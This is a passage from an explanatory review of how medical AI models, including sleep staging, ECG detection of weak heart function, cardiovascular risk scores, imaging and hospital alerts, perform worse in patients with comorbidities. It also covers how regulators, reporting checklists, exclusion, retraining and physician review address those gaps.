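He and colleagues also used the model's output to study disease. They compared REM sleep in people with and without depression, high blood pressure, rheumatoid arthritis or diabetes, using a regression:

sleep measure = β₀ + β₁ × disease + β₂ × age + β₃ × sex

Here "disease" is 1 for people with the condition and 0 for everyone else, so β₁ is the difference between patients and others of the same age and sex. Where medication records were available, the researchers also separated treated from untreated patients.

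| Condition | Difference in REM sleep | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Starts later | Antidepressants |
| High blood pressure | Starts later | Blood-pressure drugs |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Starts later | The disease |
| Diabetes | Less REM sleep | The disease |

The model's own errors could create such differences. Suppose healthy people and patients both get 90 minutes of REM sleep, but the model detects 90% of it in the healthy people and 80% in the patients. If it never mislabels other epochs as REM, it would report 81 and 72 minutes, a 9-minute difference that doesn't exist. Errors can distort the time until REM sleep starts even more, because the first REM period is often short and the model may miss it. The reported start can then move to the next REM period, more than an hour later.

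The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with the human labels and report matching findings. If the human labels are sound, this check shows that the model's errors in these patients didn't produce the differences. It is also more relevant to these comparisons than overall accuracy, because a model can be right in 80% of epochs and still give a biased estimate of REM sleep in one disease.

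The check doesn't establish why REM sleep differs. Treated patients may have been sicker than untreated ones. The regression also leaves out apnea, which is common in people with high blood pressure and can disturb REM sleep. The researchers focused on sleep measures that already differed between patients and others, which makes significant results more likely. They did, however, look for the same pattern in several data sets.

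When the device is used in a patient's home, there are usually no human labels to check its output against. In the study by Boukhechba and colleagues, the device recorded people with lupus as spending 67 more minutes awake per night than healthy participants and about 13 fewer in REM sleep. Earlier studies with wrist sensors also found that people with lupus wake more, so at least some of the difference is probably real. But breathing is normally more variable in wake than in deep sleep, and the lupus patients' breathing was more variable overall, so the model may have mistaken some of their sleep for wake. Without polysomnography, the researchers couldn't tell how much.

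## Results in cardiology, imaging and hospital care

In the radio-wave study, accuracy in each disease group was within about 4 percentage points of the overall figure. Some heart models lose far more accuracy in certain patients. One that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) is about 85% accurate in most patients but only 53% in those with a particular conduction disorder. Researchers in cardiology and hospital care often report how well a model ranks patients or how often it raises false alarms, instead of its accuracy, so their results need some conversion before being compared with those from sleep medicine.

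### Two risk scores in patients with heart failure

Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to screen or treat before a disease appears. CHARGE-AF estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation over the next five years from age, weight, blood pressure, heart failure and a few other factors. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Both are regression formulas, much simpler than neural networks, but researchers can test them by disease group in the same way.

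In *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) tested CHARGE-AF on 4.75 million people in Explorys (a pool of US health records), 445,329 in the UK Biobank research study and 174,644 patients of a Boston hospital network. About 176,000 people in Explorys had heart failure. The main measure of how well the model ranked people by risk was the concordance index, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

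The researchers considered a concordance index below 0.7 poor. CHARGE-AF scored below 0.7 in heart-failure patients in both sets of US records, and it also did much worse in people who had already had a stroke. The Pooled Cohort Equations ranked heart-failure patients about as well as they ranked people in their seventies, which meant an index of 0.58 for white women in Explorys.

Part of this loss is unavoidable because CHARGE-AF uses heart failure as a predictor, which can't help rank people who all have it. *Development and Validation of 3‐Year Atrial Fibrillation Prediction Models* shows how strong this effect can be. Its simplest model had a concordance of 0.76 in men and 0.78 in women. When the researchers split the same people by age instead, concordance was 0.61 in those under 65 and 0.57 in those 65 and older, because the split removed much of what age contributes to the ranking.

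But a narrower range of risks can't explain everything, because the calibration slopes that Kartoun and colleagues measured were also far from 1. The slope compares real differences in risk with predicted ones, and it should stay at 1 wherever the formula still holds, however similar the patients are. Among people aged 85 to 90 in Explorys, the slope for CHARGE-AF was 0.42, so if one patient's predicted risk was four times another's, the real ratio was only about 1.8 (4 to the power 0.42). In heart failure, the slope was also outside the researchers' accepted range of 0.7 to 1.3, so the formula's weights seem to fit these patients badly.

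A low calibration slope shows that the predicted differences in risk between patients are too large. Kartoun and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to overestimate risk, but the average prediction could still be right.

Diabetes causes a similar problem for the PREVENT equation for heart attacks and strokes. In people with type 2 diabetes, *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* reports a concordance for PREVENT of only 0.55 to 0.59 across sexes and racial groups, against 0.80 to 0.83 for a model built for such patients. Most of that gap came from patients who already had cardiovascular disease, for whom PREVENT isn't intended. Among patients without it, PREVENT scored 0.54 to 0.60 and the new model 0.61 to 0.67, so PREVENT was still weak in the diabetic patients it was meant for.

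### Extra heartbeats that look like atrial fibrillation

Many wearable devices check the pulse at the wrist for atrial fibrillation. Developers usually test them with two labels, fibrillation and everything else, so the second label includes other irregular rhythms. The most common of these are extra beats that come too early, singly, in pairs or alternating regularly with normal beats. They make the pulse uneven even though the patient doesn't have fibrillation.

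Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues, in *Impact of Label Granularity on Photoplethysmography Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, a 2026 conference paper, examined wrist recordings from 49 elderly hospital patients, cut into 30-second pieces. They trained the same kind of model with two, four and six rhythm labels. The AUC for fibrillation hardly changed, but macro-F1 collapsed:

| Rhythm labels | AUC for fibrillation | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 × number of labels |
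|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.700 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.350 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.799 | 0.240 | 1.44 |

The last column is the sum of the F1 scores for all the labels. It stays at about 1.4, so the extra labels added almost nothing. The simplest explanation is that the model recognised fibrillation and normal rhythm about as well as before and almost never identified the other rhythms.

False alarms were concentrated in the patients' premature beats, especially those in pairs or alternating patterns. This is partly because 30 seconds of irregular pulse may not contain enough information to distinguish the two conditions. With only 49 patients, one person with frequent premature beats could supply much of the data for a rhythm group, so the ranking of the rhythms is uncertain.

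For someone with frequent extra beats, the relevant figure is the false-alarm rate among people with that rhythm, because the overall AUC of 0.82 includes many easy comparisons with people whose pulse is regular.

### Weak heart function on the electrocardiogram

AI models can also detect weak heart function from an ECG. The reference label comes from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction. This is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. Doctors usually diagnose weak heart function, or left ventricular systolic dysfunction, when the ejection fraction is 40% or less.

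*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external tests with 101,875 patients and found a sensitivity of 86% (the share of patients with a weak heart whom the model flags) and a specificity of 79% (the share of other patients whom it correctly clears).

*Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports the accuracy of a model called DeepECG by comorbidity. The researchers trained the model at one Korean hospital and tested it on 52,787 patients at another, of whom 4.9% had left ventricular systolic dysfunction. Sensitivity was 91.5% and specificity 84.7%. The accuracy gaps in this table were calculated from the published sensitivities, specificities and group sizes, and compare patients who have each disease with those who don't.

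| Comorbidity | Patients | AUC | Specificity | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 553 | 0.859 | 21.9% | 33 points |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 4,963 | 0.875 | 57.8% | 27 points |
| Ischemic heart disease | 3,098 | 0.868 | 59.6% | 21 points |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3,280 | 0.906 | 70.6% | 13 points |
| Diabetes | 11,795 | 0.939 | 80.9% | 4 points |
| High blood pressure | 23,050 | 0.948 | 83.2% | 2 points |

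In left bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the left side of the heart late, so its walls contract at different times. The model flagged 260 of the 333 patients with this block whose hearts were not weak. In ischemic heart disease, narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle.

The groups overlap, and none of these gaps is adjusted for age or other diseases. For instance, patients with kidney disease often have narrowed arteries too, which could account for some of their 13-point gap. Chance is a minor concern, since even in the 553 patients with block, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs only from 17.7% to 26.6%.

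The AUC makes the model's performance look much better than the accuracy does. In patients with block, the AUC is 0.859, so the model still ranks them fairly well, but at the common threshold it misclassifies nearly half of them.

### A bad model or a bad threshold?

The DeepECG paper attributes the high scores to confounding. Weak hearts are common in patients with block or fibrillation, so the model learns to treat the rhythm itself as a sign of a weak heart and raises the score even when the heart pumps normally.

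The high scores in patients with block are largely justified, because 220 of the 553 (40%) did have a weak heart. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in patients at the training hospital. For a model whose predicted risks are correct, that threshold equals the average risk, which was 7.8% in those patients. Almost everyone with block has a risk above 7.8%, so even a model with correct risks would have low specificity in this group unless it separated patients with weak hearts from the rest very sharply.

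The model's positive results were less reliable in patients with atrial fibrillation than in those with a normal rhythm. Among the patients it flagged, 17% of those with fibrillation had a weak heart, compared with 25% of those with a normal rhythm. This happened even though a weak heart was twice as common in the fibrillation patients (8.6% against 4.3%), which should make a positive result more trustworthy. Fibrillation patients were 9% of those without a weak heart but accounted for a quarter of all false alarms.

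The labels may also contribute. In fibrillation, the heart fills by a different amount before each beat, so the ejection fraction depends on which beats the examiner measures. In block, M-mode, one of the methods the hospitals used, can mislead because it samples the heart along a single line while the walls move out of step. When a report gave both an M-mode measurement and one from a more reliable method, the researchers preferred the latter, but they didn't test how much the choice of method affected the labels in either disease.

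Changing the threshold can remove many false alarms without any improvement in the model's ability to rank patients. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, compared four versions of another Korean model on 1,334 ECGs from 468 patients with block:

| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 364,845 ECGs from all kinds of patients | 0.899 | 96.6% | 41.3% | 70.7% |
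| The same, then further training on block patients | 0.903 | 72.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| 6,471 ECGs that software had marked as block | 0.879 | 83.1% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| About 6,560 ECGs with block confirmed by experts | 0.841 | 72.2% | 82.6% | 77.1% |

The further training raised accuracy by 10 points, but the AUC rose by only 0.004, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. Of the 710 recordings with a weak heart, the general model would miss 24 and the retrained model about 199. The general model might therefore be the better choice for screening, despite its lower accuracy.

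The models trained only on patients with block had the lowest AUCs, and they had less than a fiftieth of the general model's training data. A developer who finds that a model is less accurate in patients with a rare disease may therefore do better to add such patients to a large mixed training set than to build a separate model.

In *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the same group (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) later reported an AUC of 0.930 for its general model in 2,813 patients with block. The group also tried several thresholds on the model's scale from 0 to 100. Moving the threshold from 20 to 40 raised specificity from 68% to 86% and lowered sensitivity from 95% to 86%. Staff of the company behind the model took part in both of these studies, and staff of another company took part in the DeepECG study, so independent tests would be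 stronger evidence.

A threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing cases, when patients are healthier than those in the training data. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* tested a model developed on Mayo Clinic patients, 7.8% of whom had a weak heart, on 4,277 adults from two Russian cities, 0.6% of whom did. The AUC was a respectable 0.82, but at the Mayo Clinic's threshold the model found only 27% of the people with weak hearts, or about 7 of 26. Accuracy was still 97% because so few people had weak hearts.

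### Using a patient's earlier tests

The DeepECG researchers tried to fix the false alarms by giving the model each patient's history. The model received the ejection fraction, its own score and the time since the test for up to three earlier visits. If a patient with block had a high score last year and a normal echocardiogram, the model could learn that a high score means little in that person.

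On follow-up recordings from the second hospital, the AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.926 in patients with atrial fibrillation and from 0.819 to 0.872 in those with block. The overall AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.940 with the ejection fractions but only to 0.920 with earlier ECGs alone, so the method mainly helps patients who have already had an echocardiogram.

The reported changes in specificity are larger, from 52% to 90% in fibrillation and from 18% to 61% in block, but they probably exaggerate the benefit. One table gives the new model's overall sensitivity as 87.4%, while another gives 80.2% for patients up to 70 and 76.7% for older ones. Overall sensitivity can't be higher than the sensitivity in both age groups, so the two tables must use different thresholds. The comorbidity results use the stricter threshold for the new model and a looser one for the old model. In fibrillation, false alarms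 fell from about 1,280 to 266, but the number of weak hearts missed rose from about 33 to 110.

### Pacemakers and lung disease

A pacemaker can change the ECG even more than block does. Each electrical pulse leaves a spike on the trace, and if the device stimulates the main pumping chambers, the signal spreads through the heart by an unusual route. Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification* that researchers have paid little attention to how ECG classification models perform in patients with pacemakers.

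Fujiki (2025), in *Impact of arrhythmias on the performance of a deep learning model*, tested a model that predicts abnormal echocardiogram findings from the ECG. Its AUC was 0.78 in patients without an arrhythmia, 0.68 in atrial fibrillation and 0.62 in patients with pacemakers. The model flagged every patient in the last two groups, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was zero, and a positive result gave the doctor no information. Extra beats from the heart's lower chambers did not reduce the AUC, which was 0.80, perhaps because most of the beats in such a recording are normal.

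The same pattern appeared in a larger German test of a different model. König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, analysed 42,291 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 31,944 patients. The overall AUC was 0.88, but it was lower when the ECG showed pacing, fibrillation, a fast heart rate or a broad electrical signal, as in conduction block.

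König and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for screening, because a doctor who sees block or fibrillation will usually order an echocardiogram anyway. Their argument is reasonable for first diagnosis, but it doesn't cover patients who need repeated checks, or clinics that use the model because of the wait for an echocardiogram.

The researchers also followed up patients whose hearts had pumped normally. Those with a high score were about four times as likely as the others to develop a weak heart later, so some false alarms may have been early warnings. But only 9% of the patients with high scores developed a weak heart over a typical follow-up of about a year, so most of the alarms were still false at the end of the study. Only 15% of all patients had a later scan.

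Some developers exclude the difficult cases instead. *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function* states that its single-channel ECG method doesn't apply to patients with complete left bundle branch block or a paced rhythm. Explicitly excluding these patients is safer than making an untested claim about them, provided the clinic's software enforces the exclusion.

Lung disease could also affect these models. In severe COPD, overinflated lungs shift the heart to a more vertical position and weaken the signal at the skin. Strain on the right side of the heart changes the trace further. Neither the DeepECG study nor the German one reports results for patients with lung disease. The effect could be small, since a weaker signal keeps its shape, but a model that associates weak signals with weak hearts would produce false alarms.

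### Chest X-rays with more than one disease

On a chest X-ray, another disease can look the same as the one the model is meant to detect. Pneumonia appears as a white patch in the lung, but fluid from heart failure, a scar from an old infection or a collapsed piece of lung can look the same. COPD can make pneumonia harder to see, because damaged lungs look darker and a patch of pneumonia in them may be faint or broken up.

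Suppose a tool detects 90% of pneumonias both in patients with otherwise clear lungs and in patients with heart failure. Among patients without pneumonia, it raises a false alarm in 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. If 20 of every 100 patients in each group have pneumonia, the tool flags 26 in the first group and 50 in the second, and 18 of those flagged in each group have pneumonia. A positive result is therefore right 69% of the time in patients with otherwise clear lungs and 36% of the time in those with heart failure, although sensitivity is the same.

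Radiologists diagnose pneumonia partly by comparing the X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. A shadow that hasn't changed for three years is unlikely to be pneumonia. A model that receives only today's image can't make that comparison, so some of its errors would come from missing information. The labels are less certain too, because a radiologist may be unable to tell infection from fluid on an X-ray. A CT scan or the patient's later recovery would give a better reference label, but doctors tend to order CT scans for puzzling cases, so a test restricted to patients with a scan would contain too many of them.

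Grouping patients by diagnosis alone can also miss the difference that affects accuracy, such as the presence of a chest drain in the case of the pneumothorax model. For X-rays, the researcher should record what else is visible in the image as well as what is in the medical record. A patient with well-treated heart failure may have clear lungs, in which case the diagnosis would not affect the model's output.

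Manufacturers have little obligation to collect such evidence in advance. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,059 radiology AI devices cleared in the United States had registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. A prospective trial would include patients as they arrive, with whatever other diseases they have, though it wouldn't necessarily report results by comorbidity.

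### Intensive care, transplants and triage

Hospital models often combine blood tests, vital signs and doctors' notes. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested three of them. One predicts death in intensive care, one predicts kidney transplant failure within 360 days, and one sorts emergency patients by urgency. They grouped patients by age, sex, ethnicity and type of donor, so their results are only indirect evidence about comorbidity.

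Besides the AUC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. It suits rare events, but random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of cases with the event, so the AUPRC tends to be higher in groups where the event is common.

| Kidney recipients | AUC | AUPRC | Share of records followed by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
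| Living donor | 0.98 | 0.70 | 5.4% |
| Deceased donor | 0.93 | 0.53 | 6.8% |
| Under 30 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 7.4% |
| Over 75 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 8.6% |

Kidneys from deceased donors failed more often, and so did those of older recipients. The AUPRC was lower in both groups, even though it tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. Failure therefore seems harder to predict in these patients. It is uncertain how much harder, because the 43,945 test records came from only 297 patients and the researchers didn't calculate confidence intervals for this task.

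Roller and colleagues suggest a cause that applies to many chronic diseases. The model estimates kidney function largely from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A frail patient with little muscle produces little creatinine, so the level can look reassuring while the kidney is failing. Cancer, severe COPD and heart failure can all cause muscle loss. This is an input shift, and a model could correct for it only with other information, such as body composition or cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle.

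In intensive care, the model had an AUC of 0.89 among 3,099 test patients. The AUPRC was 0.62 in White patients and 0.45 in Black patients, but only 24 Black patients died, and the 95% confidence interval for their AUPRC was 0.23 to 0.63. Performance in a comorbidity group with 24 deaths would be just as hard to judge, and many diseases would have fewer deaths than that in a test set of this size.

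When the researchers checked records from the triage task by hand, about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so even a perfect model would match only about 70% of them. Staff tend to rate children as too urgent and patients with heart or breathing symptoms as not urgent enough. A model trained on these labels will learn to underrate the urgency of breathless patients, and the test will score those ratings as correct.

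### Sepsis alerts and weakened immunity

Chronic disease can cause errors in a sepsis alert's labels, as in the patient whose kidneys were already failing. Weakened immunity and some drugs can also distort the alert's inputs, which typically include temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood tests such as the white-cell count. Steroids can suppress a fever and raise the white-cell count without any infection. Chemotherapy lowers the count, so a patient with a dangerous infection may never show the usual rise. Beta-blockers, common in heart disease, can keep the heart rate from rising.

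"Immunosuppressed" is a poor disease group because an alert could raise too many false alarms in people on steroids and miss infections in people on chemotherapy. These errors could partly cancel in an overall count of alerts, so researchers should separate patients by treatment, and preferably by recent white-cell count, before comparing accuracy.

The reference labels for sepsis also shift when patients have weak immunity. Hospitals often identify suspected infections in their records by looking for orders of both blood cultures and antibiotics. Doctors order both sooner for these patients and may give antibiotics as a precaution, so more patients without an infection will meet the criteria for sepsis, especially if their disease or treatment has already disturbed the organ measurements. If the alert also uses those orders as inputs, its apparent accuracy will be too high, because it is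 partly predicting what the doctor has already decided.

The kidney model of Roller and colleagues was applied to transplant recipients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system. Its AUC of 0.94 shows that a model trained on similar patients can rank them well. It doesn't show that accuracy is unaffected by immunosuppression, because there was no comparison group without the drugs. The AUC is also for kidney failure, which is a different target from infection.

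A developer's good results are a weak substitute for testing the model in patients with these diseases. At least one widely used sepsis alert performed substantially worse among hospital patients in general than its developer had reported.

### Deployed models in unfamiliar places

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews 171 studies, with 209,772 patients in total, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. Most of the models analyze scans, endoscopy images or tissue samples. The review compares the models' accuracy with that of doctors on the same cases.

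| Where the patients came from | AI | Doctors | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the development data | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

AI accuracy was 8.8 points lower in unfamiliar places, while doctors' accuracy was only 1 point lower. If the patients there had just been harder to diagnose, the doctors' accuracy should have dropped more. This suggests that something specific to the models lowered their accuracy, but the comparison is rough because the two rows in the table come from different studies of different models and diseases. The doctors' overall accuracy, 77.8%, is higher than both of their figures in the table, so the split by place must leave out some studies.

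The reviewers call the result in unfamiliar populations a "performance parity paradox", meaning that the models no longer outperform doctors but still match them, though a p-value of 0.45 doesn't establish a match. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was 76.7% accurate and doctors 82.2%, a 5.5-point difference that the reviewers also count as not significant. Only about 5% of the patient groups came from those countries, so a real disadvantage for AI could easily go undetected.

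The review is indirect evidence about comorbidity because it defines "unfamiliar" patients by location. A patient with a rare comorbidity in the developer's own hospital counts as familiar, while a patient elsewhere counts as unfamiliar even if they have the same diseases as the patients in the training data. The search ended in January 2024, so the review omits the newest models. The reviewers also excluded 339 of 510 otherwise suitable studies that gave too little information about patients or performance. Hospitals that report poorly may also test poorly, in which case the true results would be less favourable than those in the review.

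### Where the gaps are large

The largest gaps occur when a disease both changes the signal the model uses and makes the target condition more likely. For an ECG model that detects weak hearts, left bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation do both, with gaps of 33 and 27 points. The gaps are 4 points for diabetes and 2 points for high blood pressure, which usually change the ECG less.

The size of a gap does not reliably indicate its cause. In patients with block, much of the gap comes from applying a common threshold to people whose risk really is high, and a hospital could change that threshold immediately. Fibrillation and pacing disturb the input, so those models need better training or additional information. In heart failure, patients are harder to rank by risk, and the risk scores' formula also fits them less well. Triage is the clearest case of bad labels, which might give a better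 model a lower score.

The small gaps in the radio-wave study could conceal larger gaps for particular conditions, because its cardiovascular group was broad. If 90% of such a group had only high blood pressure, with the ECG model's gap of 2 points, and 10% had atrial fibrillation, with a gap of 27, the gap for the whole group would be 4.5 points.

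## What a test result is used to decide

If a test finds a 33-point gap like the ECG model's in patients with left bundle branch block, a regulator could leave those patients out of the approved use, the developer could retrain the model, or a hospital could have a doctor check the output. Each of these steps has drawbacks, and none will happen unless somebody has tested the model in those patients.

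### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including AI software, before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), makes nonbinding recommendations about what manufacturers should submit. MedTech Dive reported that FDA would finish the guidance in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

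The agency wants manufacturers to plan their subgroup analysis before the test. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, "disease variables", clinical site and equipment. The draft doesn't define disease variables, but the agency separately asks manufacturers to describe the severity, subtypes and comorbidities of their test patients. If the model does poorly in a subgroup, the device may be unsafe for those patients, and the agency may narrow the approved use.

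A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup must test enough patients from it for adequate statistical power. Without such a claim, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients, so that the results are meaningful.

This gives manufacturers a reason not to make the claim. Showing that a sleep model is at most 2 points less accurate in COPD takes about 250 COPD patients, even if the true gap is zero. A manufacturer that asks for approval in "adults" could report a result from 35 COPD patients, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way, and the approval would still cover everyone with COPD. For the claims it does make, the manufacturer should set the success criteria in advance and justify them clinically.

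Other recommendations in the draft address weaknesses in the sleep studies. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no training data, and the draft suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Confidence intervals should account for repeated measurements from the same patient. Manufacturers should also report how many recordings their software rejects as poor quality, and recalculate accuracy with every rejected recording counted as an error.

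### What European law will require

The EU AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Three of its articles bear on disease groups:

- Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety.
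- Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate".
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

None of these articles mentions comorbidity or sets a maximum accuracy gap. A developer could argue that a test set with few COPD patients is representative because few of the intended users have COPD, although the test would then reveal little about the model's accuracy in COPD patients.

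A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for some other high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Until then, manufacturers still have to follow the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence.

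Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly provided more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. For disease groups, the problem is more that the duties are too general for a developer to work out from them which diseases to test or how many patients to include.

### What researchers should report, and how often anyone tests

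A reporting checklist sets out what researchers should include in a published study. Collins, Moons and colleagues published one, TRIPOD+AI, in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including in any key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. Researchers who follow it could therefore report results by age and sex and leave out comorbidity.

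STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older checklist, STARD, which includes items on the severity of disease in patients with the target condition and on other diagnoses in patients without it. Reporting those other diagnoses is useful for assessing comorbidity. In a test of a pneumonia model, for instance, it would show how many of the patients without pneumonia had heart failure, which can look similar on an X-ray.

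Both checklists would have made the radio-wave study easier to judge, since its main text gives no group sizes or confidence intervals for the four disease groups. But a checklist only improves how a study is described, and researchers who never compared disease groups can follow it by reporting that they didn't.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for any evidence of robustness in more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A model is robust if its performance holds up when the data change.

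| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent results on several data sets | 33.3% |
| Test on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Test on deliberately shifted data | 5.9% |
| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% |

These percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that 16 had no robustness test and only five were tested at external sites. The share tested for differences between disease groups is probably smaller still, because most of these tests can be run without knowing the patients' diagnoses. As Xian and colleagues point out, even consistent results on several data sets are weak evidence if nobody knows how the data sets differ. They might all contain few patients with severe lung disease.

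Xian and colleagues propose that developers list realistic situations for each task and test the model in all of them. Their sample list for a program that drafts MRI reports includes scanner brands, image artifacts and misspelled instructions, but no comorbidities. Developers could easily add these, for example by including "patients with an old stroke" in the list for a program that looks for new strokes.

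Those figures describe research models, and the record for authorised devices isn't much better. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of those 505, 28.7% gave data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the summaries show, but a hospital choosing a device usually sees only the public summary.

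Foundation models make the problem harder because one model can perform many tasks, and each task could fail in different diseases. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on these devices.

### Leaving a disease out

The quickest response to a large gap in accuracy is to exclude patients with the disease from the approved use. This prevents errors in those patients, but they also lose any benefit from the model. That loss can be large if the disease makes the target condition more likely. The following figures are from the published results for DeepECG, the Korean model for detecting weak hearts.

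| Group excluded | Share of all patients | Share of all false alarms | Share of all weak hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 9% | 25% | 17% |

Excluding patients with fibrillation would prevent a quarter of the false alarms but leave a sixth of the weak hearts unscreened. König and colleagues argue that doctors usually order an echocardiogram when they see fibrillation or block, so they may find many of these weak hearts anyway. Raising the threshold for patients with fibrillation could be a better compromise if missing a few more weak hearts is acceptable.

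Exclusion also works only if the software or the doctor can recognise the disease. Fibrillation and block are visible on the ECG, but a sleep model that excludes heart failure would have to rely on the patient's record. In 2003, software that excluded patients by diagnosis code would have missed 74% of those with heart failure in the Swiss hospitals that Januel and colleagues studied.

### Retraining on affected patients

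Retraining the model keeps patients with the disease within its approved use, but it requires recordings from many of them. An expert needs 250 to 750 hours to label 250 nights of sleep. The developer then has to test the new model on other patients with the disease. The patients who revealed the gap in accuracy can't serve as that test if their recordings were used for retraining or to choose between versions.

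The improvement may also be smaller at clinics that didn't supply training data, as it was at one clinic in the Parkinson's study. The developer should repeat the test in all other patients too, because retraining can make a model less accurate in patients for whom it used to work well.

In the United States, a change to an authorised device may need a new application. A manufacturer can avoid this by agreeing with the regulator on a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Yoo (2025) reports in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* that the agency issued its final guidance on such plans in August 2025. A plan could, for example, allow retraining on COPD patients if accuracy in other patients falls by no more than 1 point, but the manufacturer would have to anticipate the need to retrain for that disease when writing the plan.

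### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

A third option is to let the model handle the easy cases and ask a doctor to check the rest. *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* (Bechny, Monachino and colleagues, 2023) tested this for sleep staging with recordings from the university hospital in Bern. It paired U-Sleep, also used in the Parkinson's study, with a much smaller network that estimates how far to trust each label.

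The second network receives U-Sleep's probabilities for the five stages and some of its internal features. It learns to predict the probability that U-Sleep gave to the stage the physician chose, so a low value indicates a likely disagreement. On new patients scored by the hospital's usual physicians, its AUC for detecting disagreements was 0.857, compared with 0.765 for U-Sleep's highest probability. On recordings from two senior physicians whose scoring neither network had been trained on, the advantage was smaller (0.856 versus 0.824, and 0.825 versus 0.811).

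The researchers then simulated a review by replacing the model's label with the physician's for each epoch below a confidence threshold. To reach a kappa of 0.90, the physician would have to review 25.6% of epochs in the first set of patients and 18.8% and 29.0% in the other two, or roughly 190 to 290 epochs in a night of a thousand.

The targeting helps. Raising kappa in the first set from about 0.76 to 0.90 removes nearly 60% of the disagreements. Reviewing the same number of epochs at random would remove only about 26% and raise kappa to about 0.82.

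But the simulation couldn't show how well a real review would work. The "review" copied labels the physician had made earlier, so agreement could only rise. In a real review, a physician who sees the model's suggestion may simply accept it. And since two physicians typically agree with a kappa of about 0.76, a kappa of 0.90 mostly means the result matches one physician's habits. The more recent work on confidence in Parkinson's disease also used existing recordings. A trial in a clinic would have to measure how many errors physicians correct and how much time they save.

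Bechny and colleagues checked whether the method works across diagnoses. In every sleep disorder with at least ten patients, average confidence was about 0.2 lower in epochs where the model and the physician disagreed. This is encouraging, but the patients were grouped by sleep disorder, so the result may not apply to heart, lung or immune disease.

The main drawback of review is that it takes up doctors' time, probably most in clinics with the sickest patients, whose nights contain more uncertain epochs. Review also misses any errors the model makes with high confidence.

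### Monitoring after the sale

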